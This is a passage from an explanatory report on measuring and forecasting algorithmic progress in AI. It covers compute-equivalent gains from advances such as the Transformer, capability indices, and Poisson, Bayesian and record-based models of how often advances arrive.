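To measure a gain, researchers train models of several sizes with and without the new method, keeping everything else the same. For language models, they usually record the loss, a number that falls as a model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. They fit a curve of loss against computing power for each method, then compare the computing power each method needs to reach the same loss.

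*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* made this comparison between the LSTM and the Transformer, using models with at most 29 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. Its curves have the form

$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-a}$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. For the LSTM, $A$ is 39.7 and $a$ is 0.067. For a Transformer with modern refinements, $A$ is 86.2 and $a$ is 0.093.

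Suppose an LSTM trains with 10¹⁷ operations. Its loss is 39.7 × (10¹⁷)^−0.067 ≈ 2.88 above the floor. The Transformer's curve reaches 2.88 at about 7.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, so the gain is about 14-fold. The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of computing power, starting from either model.

| Operations | Saving over an LSTM that used this many | Extra an LSTM needs to match a Transformer that used this many |
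|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 7 times | 15 times |
| 10¹⁸ | 26 times | 91 times |
| 10²⁰ | 93 times | 540 times |
| 10²² | 340 times | 3,200 times |

The gain grows down the table because the Transformer's loss falls faster as computing power increases. It would be constant only if $a$ were the same for both models. In the last row the two columns differ almost tenfold, so anyone who reports a gain should say which model used the stated computing power. The last two rows are extrapolations far beyond the experiments.

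### Why an advance can look minor at first

If an advance's gain grows with scale, no single number can describe it. Researchers usually test new ideas on small models first, where such a gain is smaller. The curves for the LSTM and the Transformer cross at about 10¹³ operations. If the curves are accurate at such small scales, an experiment using fewer operations than that would have favoured the LSTM.

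Chinchilla scaling, the better balance between model size and training data, would have been even easier to overlook. The formula in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives it a gain of about 1.1 at 10¹⁸ operations and 1.2 at 10²⁰. At 1.3 × 10²², which the paper takes as the typical budget of a notable model in 2023, the gain is 3.7.

Small experiments can also overstate an advance. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A forecaster who scores new papers by their reported gains will therefore overrate some advances and underrate others, and can correct these errors only when someone pays for a larger test.

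The measured saving depends as much on the older method used for comparison as on the scale. If a developer trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, using more computing power each time, the model's efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at about twofold.

Scale dependence also weakens forecasts that treat better methods as a simple multiplier on computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough computing power to use them, so a sudden leap in algorithms would have little effect until developers had built up more computing power. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), however, treats scale dependence as only weak evidence that past progress is a bad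 guide to future progress.

### Estimates of the yearly improvement

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), an early study of this kind, found that the computing power needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate for language models. It fitted a statistical model to more than 200 published test results from 2012 to 2023 to separate the effect of scale from the effect of better methods. It estimated that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the computing power needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year. Growth in computing power still contributed more to performance than better methods did.

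The model's weak point is its assumption that every developer had equally good methods at any given date. If developers with more computing power also had better methods, the model can attribute gains to the wrong cause. The economist Parker Whitfill argues that this could bias the result a lot in either direction. Anson Ho, the lead author, wrote in Epoch AI's 2026 article that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower, and called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

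*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of the total gain to two innovations, based on an extrapolation to 2023 levels of computing power. At that scale, switching from the LSTM to an early Transformer reduces the computing power needed by a factor of 352, Chinchilla scaling by 3.7, and everything else in the calculation by 2.6. The product is about 3,360, or 2.1-fold a year, compared with the 22,000 implied by Ho and colleagues. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the total and Chinchilla scaling for 16%.

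The finding that the gain is concentrated in two innovations is more reliable than the estimate of the total gain. If the difference between the Transformer's and the LSTM's exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations. The two innovations still accounted for most of the gain in every version of this check.

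The experiments also show why analysts can't just multiply the gains reported in separate papers. The individual gains of the tested innovations multiply to 21.7-fold in small models, but a model with all of them achieved only 7.9-fold, probably because some of the innovations solve overlapping problems.

For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, because a loss measured on one dataset means little for a model trained on another. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest dataset gave a 12.0-fold gain over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. Both together gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. That is well below 12.0 × 3.7, or 44,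 so these gains don't simply multiply either.

The experiment starts after the Transformer, so it is consistent with the finding that the Transformer mattered most. It suggests that later changes to the models themselves have been modest, at least at small scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical post from February 2026, similarly credits learning algorithms with perhaps a tenfold improvement since 2018, not counting the Transformer.

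Other estimates are much higher. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the least computing power used to reach each level of capability falls. A commenter on LessWrong objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which are widely thought to have used a lot of computing power to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could beat them easily without any great advance.

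*The Price of Progress* (2025) measures advances in money instead of computing power. It tracks the falling price of running openly available models at a given level of performance, then divides out the decline in hardware prices.

| Source | What it measures | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and datasets, small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Selected innovations, extrapolated to large models, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
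| Ho and colleagues | Published results, initial training only, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running open models | About 3-fold |
| Epoch AI (2026) | Best guess for all training | About 10-fold (80% interval 2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Catching up to a level already reached | 16- to 60-fold |

These figures measure different things, so averaging them would make little sense. A forecaster who wants to know how often new ideas arrive should give the most weight to the experiments, because the higher estimates also reflect better data and the effects of scale.

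### What the measure misses

The gain is undefined if the old method never reaches the new performance, however much computing power it gets. This is a problem for the most original advances, which may do something that had no earlier equivalent. Other advances have small gains but make large models possible. Patel and Han think this was the main contribution of much recent work on model design, which stopped training from becoming unstable or running out of memory as models grew. A comparison between small models shows almost none of this benefit.

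Better data can look like a better algorithm when analysts estimate progress from published results. This can happen with distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of BERT, the model it learned from, and took about 3% as much computing power to train. Analysts usually leave out the computing power used to train the larger model, so the small one appears to be an enormous gain in efficiency.

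Most estimates also miss improvements made after initial training, because developers publish little about how much computing power these stages use. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimated the gain for reasoning models without that information. It fitted a curve relating the initial training compute of earlier GPT models to their scores, then used it to estimate how much initial training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much on a test of PhD-level science questions, and around 10 times as much across the tests used.

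This figure is rough. Estimates for Anthropic's Claude models ranged from 1 to 100, and about half of the gain for those models, on a logarithmic scale, came from letting the model think longer before answering. Longer thinking uses more computing power on every question, which the measure does not include. Reasoning also brought essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined.

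Methods that laboratories keep secret are even harder to measure, because outsiders cannot compare models trained with and without them. Public contests to train a small model as fast as possible give some idea of how much small changes can achieve. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach used Claude to sort the gains in such contests by type and found that the largest came from changes to network design. But the contestants may not know the methods that matter most in large commercial models.

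### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A broad capability index includes the effects of secret methods and later training, because it scores finished models. It combines many benchmarks, since any single one stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes a statistical method for combining them that estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, on one scale. An analyst can then compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

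GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while the best non-reasoning models had improved by only 6 points a year.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score in September 2026, at 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. In November, *The Epoch Brief* reported a record 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The forecast from the trend for that week was about 168, and 174 was the top of its 90% interval, which started at 164. The new score may be an early sign of faster progress, but one model is weak evidence. Scores also change as results come in, and GPT-6 Astra's had risen to 169 by November.

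A single number can hide large differences between a model's abilities. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model can do useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee.

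When o1-mini and o1-preview came out in 2024, the trend line for reasoning models began at 137.3, while the line for other models stood at 132.6. The difference is worth about nine months of progress at the older pace. It does not directly measure the size of the advance, because the companies that built reasoning models were also improving their data and other training methods, and the index cannot separate the effects.

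The faster growth since then is even harder to attribute to one idea. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* (2026) dates the change to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, and links it to both reasoning and greater use of reinforcement learning. The September analysis also treats every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so its newer trend includes the effects of bigger computers and everything else developers have learned since.

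### Comparing the gains with fame

Only two of the six advances on the middle list, the Transformer and reasoning models, have a usable estimate of their own. The computer vision measurements start from AlexNet, so they don't include its gain over earlier methods. Residual networks contributed to the 44-fold improvement that followed, but nobody seems to have isolated their share. Diffusion models and layer-by-layer pretraining have no comparable figure. Adding three entries from the wide list allows a slightly longer ranking.

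| Advance | Lists | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| The Transformer | All three | About 8 in small experiments, 352 at 2023 scale |
| Reasoning models | Middle, wide | About 10 on some benchmarks |
| Chinchilla scaling | Wide | 3.7 at 2023 scale |
| Sparse mixture of experts | Wide | About 2 |
| Adam | Wide | Less than 2 |

The order matches the lists surprisingly well, but it is uncertain because the estimates use different tests and amounts of computing power. In small experiments, the Transformer's gain is smaller than the figure for reasoning models, and Epoch AI's 2025 article describes reasoning as plausibly the larger advance on the benchmarks it used. Adam's advantage over the older method may almost vanish if researchers tune that method carefully.

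The ranking also shows how much advances on the same list can differ in size. At 2023 scale, the Transformer is equivalent to more than eight doublings of efficiency, yet a simple count gives it the same weight as Adam.

Ranking by citations gives a different order, with the residual network paper above the Transformer paper, although residual networks have no measured gain. Better datasets, by contrast, gave a 12-fold gain in Patel and Han's small models but appear on none of the three lists, probably because the improvement came from years of filtering and cleaning text rather than from one memorable idea.

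## Estimating a constant rate from a few dated events

The simplest statistical model of arrivals uses only the dates of advances, not their sizes. It gives a rate, a margin of error, and the probability of at least one advance in any given period.

### The Poisson process

A Poisson process is a model in which events arrive independently at a fixed average rate. It assumes that the expected number of events per year, λ, never changes, that events come one at a time, and that the number in one period has no effect on the number in any other. The probability of exactly $k$ events in $t$ years is then

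$$P(k) = \frac{(\lambda t)^k e^{-\lambda t}}{k!}$$

At a constant rate of $\lambda$ advances a year, the chance of no advances in $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$, so the chance of at least one is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$. At 0.3 advances a year, the expected number in five years is 1.5. The chance of none is 22%, of exactly one 33%, of exactly two 25%, and of three or more 19%.

In this model, the chance of an advance doesn't depend on how long ago the last one came. If the true rate is 0.3 per year, the chance of an advance in the next five years is 78% whether the last one came yesterday or ten years ago.

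Machine learning breaks some of these assumptions. The Transformer made several later advances possible, so arrivals aren't independent, and far more people work in the field now than in 2005. The model is still a sensible starting point because it has only one unknown, which is about as many as we can estimate from six events.

### Poisson models of scientific discovery

Researchers first applied the Poisson formula to discoveries that several people made independently. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) describes a list of about 150 such discoveries that William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas compiled in 1922. Sociologists took these cases as evidence that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist. Merton broadly agreed, but pointed out that historians usually don't know how many others worked on the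 same problem and failed.

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, suggested that chance could explain the pattern. In Price's model, $k$ is the number of people who make a given discovery, not the number of discoveries in a period. Suppose there are 1,000 possible discoveries, with an average of one discoverer each. The formula predicts that 368 will have no discoverer, 368 will have one, 184 will have two, and 80 will have three or more.

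The psychologist Simonton reports in *Abstracts 1-199*, which summarises papers from 1974 onward, that this model predicted almost all the variation in Merton's list and in Ogburn and Thomas's. A later test on 579 multiple discoveries also favoured chance over inevitability. Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner objected that news of a discovery should discourage others from repeating it, and proposed a modified formula. Simonton replied that the two formulas gave nearly identical predictions, and that the data showed a small effect in the opposite direction.

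Simonton also simulated six versions of the process. They produced the same pattern of multiple discoveries and differed only in how many potential discoveries nobody made, which cannot be observed. A good fit to the Poisson formula is therefore weak evidence about how discoveries happen.

*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) disputes even the Poisson fit. It examined four datasets, including 264 cases from Merton and 1,434 from Simonton, and found more discoveries with many discoverers than a Poisson distribution predicts. One of the four datasets relies on the disruption index and shares its weaknesses, but the other three don't use it. The formula may fit the many cases with two or three discoverers but not the few with many more.

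None of this work tests whether discoveries arrive at a constant rate over time. Economists came closer by studying whether basic innovations, meaning radically new products and processes, cluster about every fifty years. The idea is usually credited to Joseph Schumpeter, though Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, doubts that he held it in that form. Silverberg points out that a Poisson process is the right model of innovation without clusters, and that some earlier researchers used tests meant for normally distributed data.

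In *Breaking the waves*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2003) merged earlier lists of basic innovations, counting each innovation once, at its earliest date. They fitted Poisson models in which the rate could change over time. A model with a curved trend and extra random variation fitted significantly better than a pure Poisson model, so innovations clustered to some extent. But the clusters followed no regular cycle, and there was no sign that one innovation set off others.

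De Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, disagree about the cycles: they fitted a different Poisson model to annual counts from 1764 to 1976 and found cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. A model with five cycles can easily fit chance fluctuations, so this is not strong evidence of regularity. Both studies also depend on lists of innovations that have the same problems as lists of machine learning advances. Silverberg acknowledges that the choice, dating and weighting of radical innovations are disputable.

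An earlier analysis by Silverberg and a colleague found that the rate of basic innovations grew by between 0.5% and 1% a year. Growth that slow would raise λ by only 10% to 22% over twenty years, which is too little to detect from six events. If the rate of advances in machine learning grew as slowly, a constant rate would be a reasonable approximation. But research effort in machine learning has grown much faster than 1% a year, so the rate of advances may have too.

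### The rate from six advances

Six advances in twenty years give a best estimate of 0.3 a year, with an exact 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.65. The lower limit corresponds to an average of 2.20 advances in twenty years, which would give a 2.5% chance of seeing six or more. The upper limit corresponds to an average of 13.06, which would give a 2.5% chance of seeing six or fewer.

McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* lists the limits for counts of up to six. For larger counts, a formula using the chi-square distribution, a link described in course notes from McGill University, gives the limits without trial and error. The table's limits for all three illustrative lists were calculated with this formula.

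| List | Advances | Rate per year | 95% interval | Chance of at least one in five years | Chance across the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 | 0.1 | 0.01 to 0.36 | 39% | 6% to 84% |
| Middle | 6 | 0.3 | 0.11 to 0.65 | 78% | 42% to 96% |
| Wide | 20 | 1.0 | 0.61 to 1.54 | Over 99% | 95% to over 99% |

The definition of an advance affects the estimated rate more than sampling error does for the middle list. The upper limit of that list's interval is about six times the lower limit, while the strict and wide rates differ by a factor of ten, and their intervals do not overlap. Sampling error is much larger for the strict list, whose limits differ by a factor of thirty. More years of data would reduce this error, but the lists would still give different rates because they count different things.

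The intervals account only for chance variation in the number of advances and assume that the list is complete and correct. The earlier adjustment for slow recognition treats the twenty years as 17.2 fully observed ones, which raises the five-year chance for the middle list from 78% to 83%.

The rate could be well above zero even if no events were observed. The upper limit on the expected count would then be 3.69, so twenty years without an advance would be compatible with a rate of up to 0.18 a year, or nearly one every five years.

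### Averaging over the possible rates

The 78% figure treats 0.3 as if it were the true rate. A Bayesian calculation starts with a probability distribution for the rate, called a prior, updates it with the data, and averages the forecast over every rate that remains possible. The usual choice for a Poisson process is a gamma distribution:

$$f(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{a-1} e^{-b\lambda}$$

The arithmetic is easy because the updated distribution is also a gamma distribution, a standard result that Selesnick (1996), in *Confidence Limits in Poisson Statistics of Small Numbers*, uses to combine repeated measurements. After $n$ events in $T$ years, $a$ becomes $a + n$ and $b$ becomes $b + T$. The prior therefore works like extra data, as if the analyst had already seen $a$ events in $b$ years. The chance of at least one event in the next $t$ years is

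$$1 - \left(\frac{b+T}{b+T+t}\right)^{a+n}$$

A common choice when there is little prior information is the Jeffreys prior, $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0$. With six advances in twenty years, the chance of at least one more in the next five years is then 1 − (20/25)^6.5, or about 77%.

Other vague priors give similar answers. Setting $a$ to 0 gives 74%, and setting it to 1 gives 79%. The choice matters more for the strict list, where the same two priors give 36% and 49%.

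An analyst who already has an opinion about the rate can put it into the prior. Someone who expects one advance a decade, and gives that view as much weight as ten years of data, would set $a$ to 1 and $b$ to 10. The five-year chance for the middle list then falls to 66%.

The Bayesian version also lets a forecaster learn from periods without an advance. When the rate is uncertain, a quiet period is evidence that the rate is low, whereas it would not change a forecast based on a known rate. Two more years without an advance would reduce the 77% to 74%.

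### Laplace's rule and events that have never happened

Dividing events by years gives a rate of zero for anything that has never happened, which would make it impossible. Laplace's rule of succession avoids this. If an event has happened in $S$ of $T$ trials, the rule gives its probability in the next trial as

$$\frac{S+1}{T+2}$$

Laplace's rule of succession starts by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, call it the oldest Bayesian account, after Bayes's own, of how to generalise from repeated observations. AI research began in 1956, so about seventy years have passed without AGI, and the rule gives a 1/72 chance, or about 1.4%, that AGI will arrive in the next year.

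The probability that Laplace's rule gives depends on what counts as a trial. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, Epoch AI, 2022) uses the example of a region that has had no earthquakes in ten years. If a trial is a decade, the chance of an earthquake in the next decade is 1/3. If a trial is a year, applying the rule ten times gives 10/21, or 48%. With daily trials, the chance is almost exactly 50%.

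The answers differ because each version of the rule implies a different prior. Before any data come in, the probability of a decade without an earthquake is 1/2 with one trial per decade and 1/11 with annual trials.

Sevilla and Erdil solve this by treating time as continuous and using a Poisson process. For an event that has not happened in $T$ years, they put the chance that it will not happen in the next $t$ years at

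$$\left(1 + \frac{t}{T}\right)^{-1}$$

This no longer depends on the time unit. Seventy years without AGI give a 12.5% chance of it in the next ten years.

The start date remains a problem. If the count starts with AlexNet in 2012, only fourteen years have passed and the ten-year chance rises to 42%, although the technology is the same in both calculations. One argument for the later date is that computers in the 1960s were so slow that those years hardly counted as attempts. But Sevilla and Erdil warn that their formula does badly when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait, because the imaginary success then has too much influence. The formula also implies that any event is certain to happen eventually.

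An analyst who starts the observation period at the first event shouldn't count that event when estimating the rate. For example, if the middle list began with layer-by-layer pretraining in July 2006, the period to the end of 2024 would be about 18.5 years. That period was bound to contain the first advance, so only the other five are evidence about the rate. They give 0.27 advances a year, while counting all six would give 0.32.

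The choice of rule matters less as events accumulate. Sevilla and Erdil estimate the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in Chile before 2030. With only the last three such earthquakes, a prior with $a = 0$ gives 62%, while Laplace's rule with monthly trials gives 76%. With fourteen earthquakes going back to 1906, the same prior gives 56%, and Laplace's rule with annual trials gives about 60%.

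### Testing whether a constant rate fits

In a Poisson process, the variance of the yearly counts equals their mean, so an analyst can divide the variance by the mean and check whether the result is close to 1. Clustering pushes the ratio above 1, and even spacing pushes it below.

The middle list has one advance in each of six years and none in the other fourteen. The mean is 0.3 advances per year and the variance is 0.22, so the ratio of variance to mean is 0.74. This is the lowest ratio that six advances in twenty years can produce, but it is only weak evidence that they were evenly spaced, because six advances arriving at random would all fall in different years 44% of the time.

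The test is almost as bad at detecting clusters. At the usual 5% level, it would reject a constant rate only if three of the six advances came in the same year, or if all six came in same-year pairs. It would usually miss a real burst of progress spread over four or five years.

Longer blocks of time can reveal slower changes, but the result then depends on the blocks.

| List | Counts per year: variance ÷ mean | Counts per five years: variance ÷ mean |
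|---|---|---|
| Middle | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Wide | 1.16 | 2.0 |

The wide list has 1, 8, 7 and 4 advances in its four five-year blocks. A constant-rate Poisson process would produce counts at least this uneven roughly 11% of the time, so the busy 2010s are only weak evidence that the rate changed. The last block's count may also be low because some advances have not yet been recognized.

Waiting times provide another test, because in a Poisson process their standard deviation equals their mean, apart from chance variation. The gaps between the six advances are 6, 3, 2, 3 and 4 years, with a mean of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Random arrivals would produce five gaps this even only about 4% of the time. People who compile short lists may merge advances that come close together, which would make the gaps look more regular than they were.

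But changing one date removes the anomaly. Dating diffusion models from the original 2015 proposal instead of the 2020 version makes the gaps 6, 3, 0, 2 and 7 years. Their standard deviation rises to 2.9, which is unremarkable for a Poisson process.

The middle list has two advances from 2005 to 2014 and four from 2015 to 2024, but this apparent doubling of the rate could easily be due to chance. If the rate were constant, each advance would be equally likely to fall in either decade, and at least four of the six would fall in the second decade 34% of the time. At least five would fall there 11% of the time, so even five would not be significant, and only all six would be convincing evidence of an increase.

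### How much data a comparison needs

Suppose one forecaster thinks the true rate is 0.2 advances a year and another thinks it is 0.4. The difference matters because the chance of at least one advance within five years is 63% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher one. The forecasters agree to accept the higher rate only if the lower rate would have at most a 5% chance of producing a count at least as high as the one observed. They also want at least an 80% chance of accepting the higher rate if it is correct.

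Twenty years of data are not enough to reliably distinguish a rate of 0.2 advances per year from a rate of 0.4. The expected counts are four and eight, and to keep false alarms below 5%, forecasters could infer the higher rate only if they saw at least nine advances. If the true rate were 0.4, they would see that many only 41% of the time.

With fifty years of data, the expected counts are ten advances at the lower rate and twenty at the higher rate, and the threshold is sixteen. The count would reach sixteen 4.9% of the time at the lower rate and 84% of the time at the higher rate. Forecasters would need about 45 years of data to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the higher rate from the lower one.

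Counting smaller advances shortens the wait. If forecasters used the wide list and disagreed over whether the rate was one or two a year, they would have the same expected counts, ten and twenty, after only ten years, but they would be measuring a different kind of advance.

Detecting a change in the rate is even harder, because both the old and new rates are unknown. If the rate doubled from 0.2 to 0.4 a year, an analyst would need roughly ninety years of data on each side of the change to detect it with the same error rates. For a doubling from one to two a year on the wide list, about eighteen years on each side would be enough.

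## Forecasting when advances cluster and differ greatly in size

Six advances are too few to show how strongly advances cluster or how much they vary in size. Records are much more common. A record is a result that beats every earlier result on the same task, so anyone with the scores can date one without judging its importance.

### Bursts and droughts in nine fields

*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) compiles nine datasets covering 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks. The datasets come from superconducting materials, protein structures, AI, computational biomedicine, three series of programming and data-science contests, Formula 1 racing, and laboratory experiments in which people took turns improving a wheel. The AI data come from Papers with Code, a site that tracked published results, and include 385 tasks and 10,439 algorithms.

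In all nine datasets, the waits between records were heavy-tailed, with a few very long waits accounting for most of the attempts. Most records came in short bursts. The number of records grew more slowly than the number of attempts, but faster than its logarithm.

The most useful finding for a forecaster is that the more attempts researchers had made since the last record, the more additional attempts they tended to need before the next. This contradicts the Poisson process and makes long-run totals hard to predict. In a Poisson process, a task with 100 expected records would usually have between 80 and 120. Yin and Wang found that the variance of the count grew roughly with the square of its mean, so the percentage uncertainty hardly shrinks as records accumulate.

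Differences between tasks could explain part of this. If some tasks are harder than others, a long wait is a sign of a hard task, so the next wait will probably be long too, even if records within each task arrive independently.

### A model of resets and refinements

Yin and Wang explain the bursts with a simple model:

1. A solution has a great many components, each with a score between 0 and 1, and its performance is a weighted sum of the scores.
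2. Some attempts are resets, which draw new random scores for every component.
3. All other attempts are refinements. They copy the best solution so far, draw a new random score for one component and leave the rest alone.
4. When a refinement improves its component, it sets a record, and later refinements move on to the next component.

The first refinement of a fresh component has a 1 in 2 chance of success, because the old and new scores are both random draws. After nine failures the chance is 1 in 11, and after 98 it is 1 in 100, because repeated failure suggests that the existing score is high. A success moves the search to a fresh component and returns the chance to 1 in 2. Successes and failures therefore both tend to come in runs.

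Resets rarely set records once the best solution so far is good, but they are the only way to replace a whole design. The number of records after $n$ attempts grows roughly in proportion to $n / \ln n$ as long as some attempts are refinements, whatever their share.

The model implies that records should come faster when everyone can see the best solution, because they can then refine it. Yin and Wang tested this on a series of programming contests. The early contests were fully open, while later ones hid the entries for the first two days. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as hidden phases of the same length. This ratio doesn't measure the difference in progress, because a contestant can set a record with a tiny gain by copying the leader's program and changing one line.

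In closed data-science contests, the current record holders set new records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's rate fell roughly in proportion to the number of attempts so far. If AI development works the same way, a company that keeps its methods secret slows its rivals more than itself.

Several things limit how far these results apply to fundamental advances. Yin and Wang measure time in attempts, and the number of attempts per year in AI has grown enormously, so a drought of 1,000 attempts might have lasted years in 2005 and weeks in 2026. Their AI data average only 27 algorithms per task and probably omit most failures, since researchers seldom publish a method that doesn't beat the old one. Kaggle, a data-science contest site, accounts for 85% of all the attempts. The great majority of records are small refinements that would not make even the wide list.

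### Searching by independent draws

The classical theory of records treats each attempt as an independent draw from a fixed distribution, like pulling numbered tickets from a very large drum. Krug, in *Records in a changing world*, reviews the main results. Each of the first $n$ draws is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance that the latest one sets a record is $1/n$. The expected number of records is then

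$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n} \approx \ln n + 0.577$$

This gives 5.2 records after 100 attempts and 9.8 after 10,000, so the last 9,900 attempts produce fewer records than the first 100. The table compares this with two other growth rules, scaled to give the same number after 100 attempts.

| Rule | Records after 100 attempts | Records after 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
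| Independent draws | 5.2 | 9.8 |
| Resets and refinements | 5.2 | About 260 |
| Constant chance per attempt | 5.2 | About 520 |

If attempts are independent draws, the expected wait for the next record is infinite. After 10,000 attempts, the next record has a 50% chance of arriving within another 10,000, but a 1% chance of taking more than 990,000, and even longer waits are likely enough to make the average infinite. A forecaster who expects heavy-tailed waits should therefore give the median wait instead of the mean.

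Real records are broken much more often than they would be if attempts were independent draws. In *On the Records* (2017), Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues examined 171 series containing 5,278 records, from sprinting and video games to supercomputers and giant pumpkins, and found that independent draws reproduced almost none of the series. The men's 100-metre record, for example, fell every year from 2005 to 2009.

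Berdahl and colleagues also found that many technologies improved steadily when measured in calendar time, and were less bursty than sports and games. Supercomputer performance and the cost of gene sequencing improved consistently from year to year, although record pumpkin sizes and building heights had long quiet periods followed by rapid gains. If effort grows quickly enough to shorten the gaps between advances, a field that is bursty when time is counted in attempts can still improve fairly steadily from year to year.

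### How heavy tails can keep growth steady

Economists have used the same theory to explain why growth continues even as ideas get harder to find. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) starts by observing that US research employment had grown sixfold over four decades while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant.

Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, treats patents as records. He assumes that researchers draw ideas from a fixed distribution and can patent an idea only if it beats every earlier idea for the same product. As past draws accumulate, a smaller share of new ideas qualifies. If the number of ideas per year grows at a constant percentage rate, this growth eventually offsets the falling share, and the number of patents per year levels off. This holds for any continuous distribution of ideas.

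The distribution does determine how big the improvements are. Kortum's model uses a Pareto distribution, a heavy-tailed distribution in which the probability that an idea's quality exceeds $x$ is

$$\Pr(X > x) = x^{-\beta}$$

If the quality of ideas follows a Pareto distribution with tail exponent $\beta$, the probability that the next record is at least $y$ times as good as the current one is $y^{-\beta}$, however good the current one is. With $\beta = 2$, one record in four is at least twice as good as the one before. If records arrive at a constant rate, this produces steady percentage growth. With a thinner-tailed distribution, such as the exponential, each record adds the same amount on average, so percentage growth slows.

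Models that treat new ideas as combinations of old ones can also produce steady growth. In Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth*, the number of possible combinations grows so fast that the limit on progress is people's ability to work through them, not a shortage of ideas.

Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, combines this with Kortum's draws. If each of $N$ ingredients can be in or out of a recipe, there are $2^N$ recipes, about a thousand with 10 ingredients and about a million with 20. Suppose each recipe's quality is a draw from an exponential distribution. The best of $K$ draws then grows only with $\ln K$, but because $K = 2^N$, $\ln K$ is proportional to $N$. If researchers add ingredients at a constant percentage rate, the best recipe improves at that rate too, even though the distribution has no heavy tail.

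The two models predict different lists of advances. In Kortum's, records arrive at a constant rate and their percentage gains keep the same distribution. In Jones's, records become more and more frequent while large ones become rare. With 10 ingredients, about half of new records beat the old one by at least 10%. With 100 ingredients, only about one in a thousand does. Performance grows at the same percentage rate throughout, but an analyst who counted every record would conclude that progress was accelerating, and one who counted only gains of at least 10% would conclude that advances were running out.

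Jones tests the predictions against patent data. US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. Kortum's model predicts a constant number like this, but by 2019 the number had risen to 186,000. A text-based measure of breakthrough patents rose more than 20-fold over the twentieth century. These increases favour the combination model, but not decisively, because legal reforms may have changed what counts as a patent and the breakthrough measure was roughly flat from 1950 to 1980.

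Neither model allows the supply of ideas to run out. *A Coupon-Collector Model of Machine-Aided Discovery* (Vempaty, Varshney and Varshney, 2017) does, by treating discovery as repeated draws from a finite set, which often turn up something already known. With 100 equally likely items, a searcher has found about 63 of them after 100 draws and 87 after 200. No one knows whether fundamental ideas in machine learning can run out in this way.

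### Speedruns and machine learning benchmarks

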